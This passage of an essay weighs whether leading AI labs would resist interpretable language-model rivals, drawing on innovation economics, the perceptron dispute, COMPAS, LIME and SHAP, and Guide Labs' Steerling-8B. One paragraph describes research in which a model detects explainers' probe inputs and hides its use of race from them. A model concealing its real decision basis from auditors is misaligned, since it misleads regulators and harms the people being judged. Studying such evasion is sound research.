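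The leading AI labs also compete with each other. Filatrella and De Liso leave markets with more than two competitors to future work, but their share formula can easily be extended by dividing A's performance by the total performance of all competitors. Suppose three labs each have a performance of 0.15. Another unit of research then brings each of them 1.16. If a newcomer with a performance of 0.05 joins them, the figure falls to 1.10. The labs were already past the point where more competition increases the incentive to do research, so the newcomer slightly reduces it. This is an extension of a simple model and nobody has tested it on AI, but it suggests that a new rival selling much the same thing needn't speed the labs up at all. To do that, it would have to threaten them in a way that they don't already threaten each other.

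### Cheap money can beat a better technology

The interest rate matters almost as much as the technology. When A pays 5% interest, B ends up behind if it has to pay more than about 25%, even though its technology has five times the potential. When A pays 10%, that threshold rises to about 30%. B benefits from its technology's greater potential only if it can pay for the research needed to realize it.

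Research efficiency has a similar effect. With A's efficiency held at 2.55, B takes the lead only if its efficiency is above about 2. Up to that point, a more efficient B also raises A's final performance, consistent with the table.

Filatrella and De Liso suggest that a bank may lend more cheaply to a firm it has dealt with for years, or may see the old technology as less risky to improve. They conclude that lenders can help decide which technology wins. They also point out that venture capitalists may be willing, or even eager, to take risks a bank would avoid, which helps newcomers.

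For an interpretable AI start-up, r is the return its investors demand. A rate of 25% would be very high for a bank loan, but investors in a risky young company may well want that much. An established lab that can raise tens of billions on easier terms might therefore stay ahead of a technology with more potential without targeting the start-up.

### The profits an incumbent would replace

So far A has been able to improve only its old technology. A real firm could also develop the new one itself, but in 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason it might be slow to do so. Gilbert (2006) sets out the argument in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation.

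Suppose a monopolist will earn 60 from its old technology if nothing changes. A new technology would earn its owner 100, because it is so much better that the old one no longer limits its price. (Economists call such an innovation drastic.) An outsider who develops it gains 100, but the monopolist gains only 40, because it gives up the 60 it would have earned anyway. If development costs 50, the outsider goes ahead and the monopolist doesn't. Economists call this the replacement effect, since the monopolist would partly be replacing its own profits.

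The argument is weaker for AI labs than it looks. Arrow's monopolist has no competitors, and fierce competition in the old product shrinks the profit that the firm has to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely, so each may be protecting less than its revenue suggests. (What counts is the income from existing models minus the cost of running them. A lab can lose money overall, because it spends so much on new models, and still have a lot to protect.)

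Gilbert also warns that the result for cheaper ways of making old products doesn't carry over neatly to new products. Greenstein and Ramey showed in 1998 that a monopolist can sometimes gain more from a new product than a newcomer would, by selling the old and new versions to customers who will pay different amounts. A lab might do this by selling a readable model to banks at a premium while still selling its opaque model to everyone else. The replacement effect would be strongest if the readable model made the opaque one obsolete.

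### Paying to keep a rival out

Arrow's monopolist can keep using its old technology because nobody else is about to invent the new one. In 1982 Gilbert and his fellow economist David Newbery studied a monopolist that does face such a rival. In their model, an incumbent and a newcomer compete for a patent, and whoever spends more on research is sure to get it.

A more modest invention than before might raise the incumbent's profits from 60 to 65. If the newcomer gets the patent instead, the old and new technologies compete and each firm earns 25. The newcomer will therefore spend up to 25 to win the patent. The incumbent will spend up to 40, the difference between earning 65 as a monopolist and 25 as one of two competitors. It outspends the newcomer even though the invention adds only 5 to its profits.

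Awaya and Krishna (2019) explain in *Startups and Upstarts* that a monopoly's profit, m, is normally more than twice what each of two competitors would earn, d. The incumbent therefore loses more from competition (m − d) than the newcomer gains (d). It can come out ahead by paying for the invention even if it is worse at research, for example if the invention costs it 35 and costs the newcomer 20. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* describes their thesis as a reason for an inefficient monopolist to outspend better rivals.

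This is the most direct economic case for a deliberate defence, but Gilbert lists assumptions behind it that fit AI badly. The argument assumes that the patent gives complete protection and that there is no other way into the market. No single patent covers interpretable AI, and a lab that blocked one approach would leave others open. The argument also assumes that the newcomer and the incumbent can't make a deal. If they can, the firm that can invent at lower cost does the work and then sells the patent. Any price between 25 and 40 leaves both firms better off than competing. An incumbent that can buy a successful rival later has less reason to outspend it now.

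The incumbent must also be a monopolist. Suppose three labs each earn 30, and each of the four firms would earn 22 if a newcomer entered. Keeping the newcomer out is worth 8 to each lab, while getting in is worth 22 to the newcomer. The labs would lose 24 between them, so they could afford to stop it if they acted together, but each would prefer one of the others to pay. For the same reason, a lab that buys an interpretable start-up probably wants the staff or the technology, since buying it only to eliminate it would mean bearing the full cost of a benefit shared with competitors.

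### When the research might fail

Gilbert and Newbery's model assumes that the bigger spender is certain to win. In practice, the outcome of research is uncertain, and Reinganum (1984) found in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* that this uncertainty can reverse their result. In Reinganum's model, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and so wins less than half the time.

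A simplified case shows why. An incumbent and a newcomer each consider a research project for the coming year. If both succeed, each firm is equally likely to have finished first. The table shows what a successful project would be worth to each firm, using the profits from the two examples above.

| Type of invention | Chance that the other firm succeeds | Value to the incumbent | Value to the newcomer |
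|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic | 20% | 42 | 90 |
| Drastic | 90% | 49 | 55 |
| Modest | 20% | 8 | 22.5 |
| Modest | 90% | 18.5 | 13.75 |

The 42 in the top row is a weighted average of two cases. If the newcomer fails (an 80% chance), success takes the incumbent from 60 to 100, a gain of 40. If the newcomer succeeds too (a 20% chance), success gives the incumbent an even chance of getting 100 instead of nothing, which is worth 50. Success is worth much more to the newcomer because it has no existing profits to lose.

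The incumbent has the stronger incentive only in the bottom row, where the invention is modest, so the two technologies would compete closely, and the newcomer is very likely to succeed. In a survey, Gilbert makes a similar point about Reinganum's approach. The incumbent invests less when the invention is drastic. But pre-emption can return if the old technology is a close enough substitute for the new one, and the incumbent may then invest at more than twice the newcomer's rate.

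For most buyers, interpretable language models in 2026 are a modest improvement at best, and an established lab has little reason to expect one to win its customers this year. They therefore probably belong in the third row, where the incumbent's incentive is weakest. If the labs do respond for commercial reasons, these numbers suggest they will do so late, once the rival looks likely to succeed.

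Awaya and Krishna add another reason why newcomers win, unrelated to existing profits. In their model, neither firm knows whether an invention is possible, but the incumbent has better information, and this hurts it. Suppose the odds start even, the incumbent's private evidence is right 80% of the time and the start-up's 60%, and the research is worth pursuing only if its chance of working is above 25%.

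If the incumbent's evidence is bad, it estimates a 20% chance that the invention is possible and quits. The start-up infers from this that the incumbent's evidence was bad. If the start-up's own evidence is good, it combines the two and estimates a chance of about 27%, which is just enough to carry on. The incumbent would have reached the same estimate if it had known what the start-up knew, but the start-up's evidence is too weak to be worth waiting for. The start-up is then alone in pursuing an invention that may well be possible. An AI lab that abandons research on readable architectures might be making this mistake, or it might be right to stop.

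### What disk drive makers did

These theories describe opposing effects, so it takes data to find out which is larger. The best evidence comes from outside the AI industry. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) studied makers of computer hard disks between 1981 and 1998, when 3.5-inch drives replaced 5.25-inch ones in desktop computers. Established firms tended to adopt new drive sizes later than newcomers did, and many never adopted them.

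Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, then what the drives cost to make. Finally, he inferred the cost of starting to make the new size from when firms chose to do so. He combined these estimates in one model so that he could remove one motive at a time and simulate how the industry would have developed without it. The 2013 draft of the paper measures the gap as the difference between the percentages of newcomers and of established firms that had adopted the new drives, averaged over several years.

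| Version of history | Gap between newcomers and established firms |
|---|---|
| As estimated | 10.3 points |
| Established firms ignore lost sales of old drives | 5.3 points |
| No firm tries to get in before its rivals | 16.5 points |
| Both kinds of firm face the same start-up cost | 51.7 points |

To produce the second row, Igami split each established firm in two, so that one half sold old drives and the other could develop new ones without regard to the effect on the first. This roughly halved the gap. In the published version, the replacement effect accounts for at least 57% of the gap. The third row shows that pre-emption also had an effect, since established firms would have been even slower without it.

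The last row is the most surprising. Igami estimates that established firms could start making the new drives for less than half of what it cost newcomers (1.99 against 4.60 in the model's units), yet they were still late. This is evidence against the idea that old firms are slow because they have become bad at new things. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the newcomers' figure includes the cost of entering the industry. Igami thinks 4.00 of the 4.60 may be an entry fee that a firm could recover by selling the business, in which case newcomers may have been better at the innovation itself.

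Timing also matters. In Igami's estimates, an established firm's chance of adopting the new drives in a given year climbed to 37% in 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making them, and it wasn't worth joining them. If AI followed the same pattern, some labs would switch in a rush, and the rest would be too late to benefit from switching.

The disk drive industry differed from AI in two ways that may weaken the comparison. Disk drive makers shared a technical roadmap and knew what the next product would look like, but nobody yet knows what a successful interpretable rival to the leading language models would look like. The two sizes of drive also went into the same desktop computers, so each sale of a new drive was quite likely to replace a sale of an old one. An interpretable model sold mainly to banks and hospitals would take fewer of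 a lab's existing sales, so the replacement effect would be smaller.

### When buyers also want explanations

Filatrella and De Liso's customers care about a single performance score, but an interpretable rival offers something that the score leaves out. The following illustration is hypothetical, and its numbers are chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose that a buyer judges a model by

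value = capability + w × interpretability

where w is the weight that the buyer puts on being able to understand the model. A student who wants help with an essay might have a w near zero, and a bank that has to justify refusing a loan might have a high one. The prices are the same. A lab's opaque model scores 10 for capability and 0 for interpretability, and a rival's readable model scores 7 and 5. A buyer prefers the rival when 7 + 5w is greater than 10, which means when w is above 0.6. In general, buyers switch when w is above

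(lab's capability − rival's capability) ÷ (rival's interpretability − lab's interpretability)

The lab can raise this threshold by improving its model's capability, which makes the top of the fraction larger, or by adding tools that partly explain its existing model, which makes the bottom smaller. The table assumes that buyers' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What the lab offers | Capability | Interpretability | Buyers switch if w is above | Rival's share of buyers |
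|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opaque model | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 70% |
| The same model, partly explained | 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 50% |
| A more capable opaque model | 12 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| A more capable model, partly explained | 12 | 2 | 1.67 | 17% |

A bank with a w of 0.8 values the opaque model at 10 and the readable one at 11, so it switches. When the lab adds its partial explanations, the bank values the opaque model at 11.6 and stays. The lab's explanations are still much worse than the rival's (2 against 5), but they only have to be good enough for the lab's lead in capability to make up the difference. Doing both together works better than either alone, and leaves the rival with only the buyers who care most about understanding the model.

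Improving explanations may also take less research than improving capability. Suppose research on each quality slows down as it does in Filatrella and De Liso's model, and the lab is equally efficient at both, but it is halfway to the ceiling on capability and has barely started on explanations. A unit of research then adds 0.37 to interpretability for every 0.14 it would have added to capability. Explanations add more value for any buyer with a w above about 0.37.

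The scores in this illustration are the buyer's beliefs, which could be wrong. Suppose the bank rates the lab's explanations at 2, but they describe the model so poorly that they should score 0.5. If the bank knew this, it would value the lab's model at 10.4 and choose the readable one, which it values at 11. Instead it stays with the lab and pays for explanations that tell it little about the model. The test on the scrambled image network suggests that buyers can't easily detect such poor explanations.

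Adding the two scores together also assumes that enough capability can make up for any lack of interpretability. That is reasonable for a buyer who prefers interpretability, but not for one who is legally required to have it. If a regulator insisted on an interpretability score of at least 4 for lending decisions, the bank would have to leave the lab whether the lab's model scored 12 or 50 for capability. The lab could keep the bank only by producing much better explanations, selling a readable model of its own, or persuading the regulator to accept a score of 2.

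## How did earlier contests between opaque and interpretable methods turn out?

Performance only partly explains the results of earlier contests between opaque and interpretable methods. In the 1960s, much depended on who controlled research funding. In criminal justice and lending, where interpretable methods have been about as accurate as opaque ones, more has depended on who could charge for the product and what regulators would accept as an explanation.

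### When the readable approach was the incumbent

Symbolic AI builds programs out of explicit statements and rules, like the first bank's rules for loans, so people can read them. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt built a rival, the perceptron, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. It was an early neural network that learned from examples. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine, which had a grid of 400 inputs, 512 intermediate units and 8 outputs. Each intermediate unit received signals from up to 40 of the inputs. Each output multiplied the intermediate units' signals by adjustable weights, added up the results, and fired if the total passed a threshold. Training changed only those weights.

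Neither neural networks nor symbolic AI was clearly ahead in 1958, but symbolic AI led by the mid-1960s. Marvin Minsky, one of its leaders, and his colleague Seymour Papert then set out to find what perceptrons could not do, partly because of concerns about money. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were seeking funds for bigger machines although the work seemed to be making no progress. Papert later admitted that he had felt some hostility and had believed the field was wasting money and effort on perceptrons.

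The main results of *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) are proofs that a perceptron cannot learn certain tasks, however long it trains. In the simplest example, the perceptron has two inputs and should fire only when exactly one of them is on. It must stay silent when both are off, so the threshold can't be below zero. Each input alone must push the total past the threshold, so any weights that achieve this will also make the perceptron fire when both inputs are on.

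The same reasoning works for pictures. Suppose each intermediate unit takes input from only a small patch, and the machine has to detect whether a drawing is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert took a long drawing in two pieces, designed so that a change at either end would join the pieces but changes at both ends would leave it in two. Say the original drawing scores −1, and any score above 0 means "connected". Each change alone has to add more than 1, say 1.5. No unit covers both ends, so making both changes adds 3, which brings the score to 2, and the machine wrongly classifies the two-piece drawing as connected.

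These proofs are correct, but they apply only to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. One extra unit solves the two-input problem. Suppose each input has a weight of 1 and the output has a threshold of 0.5. The extra unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and it then subtracts 2 from the total. With one input on, the total is 1 and the output fires, but with both on, the total is 0 and it doesn't. Rosenblatt and his colleagues knew that extra layers would help but lacked a good method for training them.

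In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert had no proof that multilayer perceptrons would fail. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to find out whether they were right. Readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, but Papert (1988) said that it had demonstrated "something much less than this".

David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people can't see at a glance whether a complicated drawing is connected either, so the perceptron's failure at this task hardly counted against it as a model of human perception. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated a provisional design as the final one. Bernard Widrow, who ran a neural network group at Stanford, thought the proofs were sound but irrelevant to the more complicated networks that people were already studying.

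### How the money moved

Much of the money for the first wave of neural network research had gone before the book came out, though the book often gets the credit for ending that wave. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) still gives it that credit. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that his office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA preferred symbolic AI. According to Denicoff, Rosenblatt was failing to attract more money well before 1969 because he wasn't promising practical applications.

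Other groups had also left neural network research. At Stanford Research Institute, funding for a neural network project ran out in 1966, and the researchers moved to symbolic robotics. Widrow was applying his learning method to antennas and telephone systems. By the time the attack appeared in print, few people were in a position to answer it. An amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget then restricted its funding to research with direct military relevance, and a colleague recalled that Rosenblatt's grants "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

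Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the usual reading of the proofs resulted from symbolic AI's rise and its control of resources. The dates of the funding decisions support this. He also denies that either side had the intrinsically better case. That seems too generous to the perceptron camp, which in 1969 was promising machines it didn't know how to train. In fairness, the symbolic camp didn't know how to train them either, and its guess about larger machines did as much damage as its theorems.

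In this case, unlike those of the ships and car engines, the defenders themselves said they acted because of the rival. Minsky and Papert tried to show that the alternative was a dead end rather than improving symbolic AI to keep it ahead, so this isn't a sailing ship effect. Arguing against a rival takes less effort than improving a technology, and it can be just as effective when a few funders decide what gets built.

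It worked for about fifteen years. In the mid-1980s David Rumelhart and colleagues developed the missing training method, back-propagation, which calculates how a small change to each weight, in every layer, would affect the error. By one count cited by Olazaran, the number of neural network researchers rose from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. ARPA, by now called DARPA, commissioned a study that proposed spending $390 million over eight years. The agency was the main backer of symbolic AI, the incumbent approach, and had funded about three-quarters of American AI research between 1964 and 1974. It responded cautiously, approving $33 million over 28 months, partly to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other conventional methods.

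Symbolic AI was meanwhile having its own problems. Its commercial form was the expert system, a program that applied rules taken from human specialists. Senator puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. The rules were costly to write and maintain, they failed on unfamiliar cases, and the systems couldn't learn. General-purpose workstations also overtook the specialised computers that companies had built to run expert systems. None of the best-known firms that sold tools for building these systems survives, but the techniques survived as features of larger products such as Oracle's databases.

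Symbolic methods now mostly work alongside neural networks. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* gives the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of permitted moves. It also reports that in 2025 most respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence. The computer scientist Richard Sutton disagrees, and thinks adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is probably a mistake. Symbolic methods lost their lead mainly because hand-written rules, though readable, couldn't cope with language and images. Forty years later, their best-known successes are as components of less readable systems.

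### Risk scores for defendants

American courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin sets it against the following rule list, which predicts arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
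4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like something a tired clerk might have written, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to remove more than one percentage point of error to earn its place. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to discard whole families of lists that can't contain the best one. On the Broward data it took less than a minute to find the best list and prove that it was the best.

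According to Rudin, the list and COMPAS make similar proportions of each kind of error on these data. In a similar comparison, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions about 67%. Neither is impressive, since about 45% of the people in the data were arrested again, and predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right about 55% of the time.

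Equivant (formerly Northpointe), which sells COMPAS, replied that the study confirmed its product's accuracy. It also objected to Dressel and Farid's statement that COMPAS uses 137 pieces of information. It said that most of those are used to assess what help a person needs, and that only six go into the risk score.

That matters for Rudin's argument that long questionnaires invite typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, while a form with six has about a 6% chance. If Equivant is right, the risk score is much less exposed to mistakes than its critics suggest, but it was also simple enough to publish. Rudin also says that COMPAS's own documentation suggests the model would be interpretable if it weren't a trade secret.

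Secrecy harmed the public debate about COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica tried to work out from the outside how COMPAS behaved by building a simple model of its scores. That model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin objects that a model can match another's predictions while using different information. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so an outsider's model can use race where COMPAS may use only age and criminal history. Explanations built after the fact generally have this weakness, and here it misled people trying to hold the system to account.

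COMPAS remained in use despite the free alternative. In 2016, before most of this research appeared, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores if they also received written warnings about the tool's limits. California passed a law to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessment, which Rudin feared would bring in more proprietary tools, but voters overturned it in 2020. The argument about accuracy seems to have had little effect on either decision. Courts buy software, training and support along with a score, and nobody had much reason to package and sell the free alternative, which was four lines of text.

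### How to explain a decision afterwards

Lending is a harder market for opaque models because American law requires lenders to tell applicants the specific reasons they were refused. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, can produce reasons for almost any model's decisions without examining its internal workings.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, works by making small changes to a case. For the woman whose debts took 50% of her income, it would generate many similar applicants, run each through the bank's model, and fit a simple equation to the results, giving more weight to the applicants most like her. The equation would have one coefficient for each fact about the applicant. If the coefficient for debts was large, LIME would give her debts as the reason for the refusal.

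The result depends on what counts as similar. Suppose the bank's model has, in effect, learned to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. If the invented applicants have debts of 45% to 55% of income, the model refuses them all, and the basic form of the method shows debts as having no effect. If their debts range from 30% to 70%, it shows that debts matter, even though the model is the same.

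SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It asks how the prediction changes as the model learns each fact about the applicant. To leave a fact out, it typically fills in values from other applicants and averages the results. For a hypothetical applicant with high debts and a new job, the answers might be:

| What the model knows | Chance of refusal |
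|---|---|
| Neither fact | 20% |
| Her debts | 50% |
| Her new job | 30% |
| Both | 80% |

Her debts add 30 points to the prediction if they are included before the new job, and 50 if they are included after it. SHAP takes the average, 40. The same calculation gives 20 for the new job, and the two averages add up to the full 60-point rise from 20% to 80%.

Her new job and her debts together add 20 points more risk than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP splits those 20 points evenly between the two, which is fair in a precise sense but hides something the applicant would want to know. If she keeps her debts but waits until her job is no longer new, her risk falls by 30 points, although the explanation assigns only 20 to the job.

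Both methods also have to query the model about applicants who don't exist, which makes cheating possible. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) used the COMPAS data to build a model that based its decisions about real defendants on race. The model detected the artificial cases that the explainers generated and decided those on harmless grounds, and the explanations often pointed to those grounds. A regulator therefore can't safely rely on the explanation alone, even if the lender is honest.

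LIME and SHAP plausibly help keep opaque models in regulated markets, since a ranked list of factors is close to what a refusal letter needs. Rudin notes a similar opening in European data protection law, where the debated "right to an explanation" doesn't require an interpretable model and may not require an accurate explanation. America's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was stricter in 2022. It told lenders that a complicated model was no excuse for failing to give specific reasons, and that they had to be able to check the accuracy of any after-the-fact explanation. But to show that LIME and SHAP kept opaque models in use, one would need to know what lenders would have done without them. Some would have switched to interpretable models, and others might have sent vaguer letters.

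### A contest about credit

In 2018 FICO, the company behind America's best-known credit score, ran a competition with several universities and Google. It supplied anonymised data on home-equity loans and asked entrants to build an opaque model that predicted repayment, then explain it.

Rudin's group at Duke University ignored the first half of the instructions. Its entry sorted the facts about a borrower into small groups, calculated a risk score for each group, and combined those scores into a final one, so a loan officer could follow every step. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin report that the entry's accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best opaque models they tried. They also say that the organisers didn't let the judges use its interactive display. The entry didn't win, but FICO gave it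 a separate recognition award for going beyond what the competition had asked.

That account comes from a contestant, and it makes the organisers sound more hostile to readable models than the result suggests. First prize went to a team from IBM Research whose method also produced short logical rules. The organisers assumed that entrants would need opaque models, but they rewarded two readable ones. FICO's own commercial score remains proprietary, although the company publishes the broad categories it uses.

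### Who profits from opacity?

Rudin offers a commercial explanation for why opaque models persist. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if the model were simple enough for customers to copy onto a card. It also doesn't bear the harm when an error lengthens someone's prison sentence, so it has little reason to be careful. Rudin would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker proposal would require sellers of opaque models to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task.

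One argument for secrecy is that it stops people from gaming a score. Rudin answers that raising a well-designed score should require real improvement, so someone who raises their credit score should have become a better borrower. Her answer works when people raise their score by paying off debts, but it works less well for fraud detection, where criminals could learn from a published rule exactly what to avoid.

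Others reject the idea that explanation should come first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) notes that doctors have long prescribed drugs they knew were effective without knowing how they worked. On this view, testing a model carefully matters more than explaining it. But Rudin's stronger proposal only applies when the readable model is equally accurate, so the real dispute is about how often readable models match opaque ones, particularly on data that isn't tabular.

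Rudin concedes in her own paper that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that many organisations have no one trained to build them. A firm might therefore choose an opaque model simply because it is easier, and outsiders could not distinguish it from a firm protecting its profits. Rudin also accepts that applying the mandate too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful problems, and suggests paying the developers of public models a lump sum.

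The argument that interpretability threatens profits is even weaker for leading language models. Anyone can copy a rule list, but an interpretable language model with billions of weights would be as easy to keep secret as an opaque one, and nearly as expensive to run. Its developer could show customers which concepts influenced an answer and still charge for every token. AI labs may have other reasons to avoid interpretable designs, but fear of being copied shouldn't be a main one.

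A large company can offer the readable method itself, as Microsoft does. Its researchers developed explainable boosting machines, which predict by adding up separate contributions from each fact and from selected pairs of facts. The algorithm learns each contribution through many small corrections, and anyone can plot a fact's contribution as a curve. For a loan, one curve might show how risk rises with debt, and a bank that found a suspicious dip could correct the curve directly.

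The work grew partly out of a 1990s project in which Rich Caruana, who later led the work at Microsoft, helped predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a simpler one trained on the same data had learned that asthma *lowered* the risk. The pattern arose because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A system that relied on the pattern might have sent them home. The team decided not to use the neural network on patients, because it might have learned the same thing and nobody could check. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues showed that an additive model of this newer kind could match the accuracy of opaque methods on pneumonia data and make the asthma error visible.

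Since 2019, Microsoft has offered explainable boosting machines in a free software package called InterpretML. The package also includes LIME and SHAP, so Microsoft could serve both customers who wanted a readable model and those who wanted to explain an opaque one. Microsoft gave up little by doing this, because explainable boosting machines work on tables of data and don't replace the language models it sells access to. A readable language model would compete with those directly, so the release of InterpretML is weak evidence of how Microsoft would treat one.

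## How strong are today's interpretable and verifiable challengers?

No challenger yet looks strong enough to take much business from a leading lab. Steerling-8B, from the start-up Guide Labs, is a working language model that people can partly read, but its test scores resemble those of small opaque models from around 2023. Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, is a design with a mathematical safety argument. Kona, from the start-up Logical Intelligence, solves a kind of puzzle that language models find hard. Nearly all the evidence about these systems comes from their own developers. (OpenAI's experimental weight-sparse transformers are also interpretable by design, but they come from an incumbent.)

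### How Steerling-8B produces a word

Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary stack of 32 transformer layers. It doesn't write strictly from left to right. Instead it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills in the ones it is surest of first, which makes it a "diffusion" model. In a standard language model, the list of numbers that leaves the last layer, called the hidden state, goes straight to an output layer that scores every possible token. Guide Labs put a concept module in between. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, describe how the module splits the hidden state into three parts:

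hidden state = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

Guide Labs fixed the 33,732 known concepts before training, and each has a label, such as "gradient descent", "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine". A separate program marked where these concepts appeared in more than a trillion tokens of text so the model could learn to recognise them. The 101,196 discovered concepts start without labels. The model learns them during training to capture what the known concepts miss, and the residual is whatever neither set captures.

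For each token, the module estimates how active every concept is, from 0 to 1. Each concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each list by the concept's activity and adds up the results, using at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts per token.

The output layer is linear, which means that it scores a token by multiplying each number in the hidden state by a weight and adding up the products. Multiplying a sum gives the same answer as multiplying its parts and adding them, so each concept's share of the score is exact. With invented numbers, the score for the word "refuse" in the loan case might break down like this:

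| Source | Activity | Effect on the score at full activity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Debt" (known) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| "Employment history" (known) | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Discovered concept no. 51,204 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Residual | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 4.5 |

Setting "debt" to zero and leaving everything else unchanged would lower the score by exactly 1.8. LIME and SHAP can only estimate such effects from outside the model.

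But the explanation is exact only for the last step. The table doesn't explain why "debt" was 0.9 active, because that value was computed in 32 layers that are as hard to read as any other transformer's. The applicant would learn that her debts counted against her, but not whether the model had applied a 40% limit or included the car loan she had finished paying off. Steerling-8B can also estimate which words in the prompt mattered and retrieve training text that resembles its answer. Madsen and colleagues call the retrieval a proxy for influence rather than a causal account.

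### How much of the answer can people read?

Madsen and colleagues find that concepts, rather than the residual, account for 87.6% of each score in the base model and 89.3% in the version that follows instructions. These figures count discovered concepts together with known ones, so they don't necessarily mean the models are close to transparent.

Morishige (2026), an engineer at the Japanese firm Classmethod, measured the contributions of known and discovered concepts separately in *Can You See What's Inside?* Morishige ran the released base model on a desktop machine and found that known concepts supplied only 7–18% of the contribution for each token, while discovered concepts supplied most of the rest. The trial used a single short sentence about the Python programming language, so the percentages could be quite different for other text. But it is the only outside measurement among the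 evidence considered here, and it suggests that most of what passes through the concept module has no label. Guide Labs has since worked on naming the discovered concepts. That may succeed, but naming them afterward is post-hoc interpretability, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

The company's measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. Suppose the known concepts add 6 points to a score, the discovered concepts subtract 5, and the residual adds 1. By this measure, concepts account for 11 of the 12 points, or 92%. But the concepts together add only 1 point to the final score of 2, and the residual adds the other.

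A deeper problem is that, in normal use, the model would give the same answer even if the module had picked the wrong concepts. The module calculates the residual by subtracting the concepts from the hidden state, so adding the two back together always returns the original hidden state. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) lays out the model's computation in numbered steps and shows the concept information being removed in one step and added back in the next.

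Guide Labs' training discourages the model from relying on the residual. It penalises the model when the concepts fail to account for the hidden state, and it randomly deletes parts of the residual so that the model can't depend on it. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a stricter, earlier design with no residual, which forced every prediction through concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in models with about 1.5 billion weights, and kept the residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a short passage, the model without a residual scored about 31% and the model with one scored about 36%. Guessing gets 25%, so removing the residual lost nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

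Guide Labs' February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several tests. This result and the training comparison could both be true if the residual helps more in training than in answering, or if larger models need it less. Anyone can download the model for free and check the February result. Outsiders can't easily repeat the training comparison, though, because Guide Labs released the code for running the model but not for training it.

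A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. The best evidence against this comes from steering tests, in which researchers turn a concept up or down and watch the output. When Morishige asked the model to continue a sentence about what matters when renting an apartment, it wrote about location and nearby schools. With a concept for landlord and tenant law turned up, it wrote about unpaid rent and eviction.

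Labelled concepts clearly affect what the model writes, but building them in did not by itself give people reliable controls. When Madsen and colleagues tried steering the model toward 72 randomly chosen concepts late in the main training run, about a third never became active, however strongly they steered. After they trained the model specifically to respond to steering, its average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, as judged by another language model.

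### How capable is it?

Guide Labs' web summary *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which shares its title with the technical report, compares the base model with six opaque models of similar size on seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
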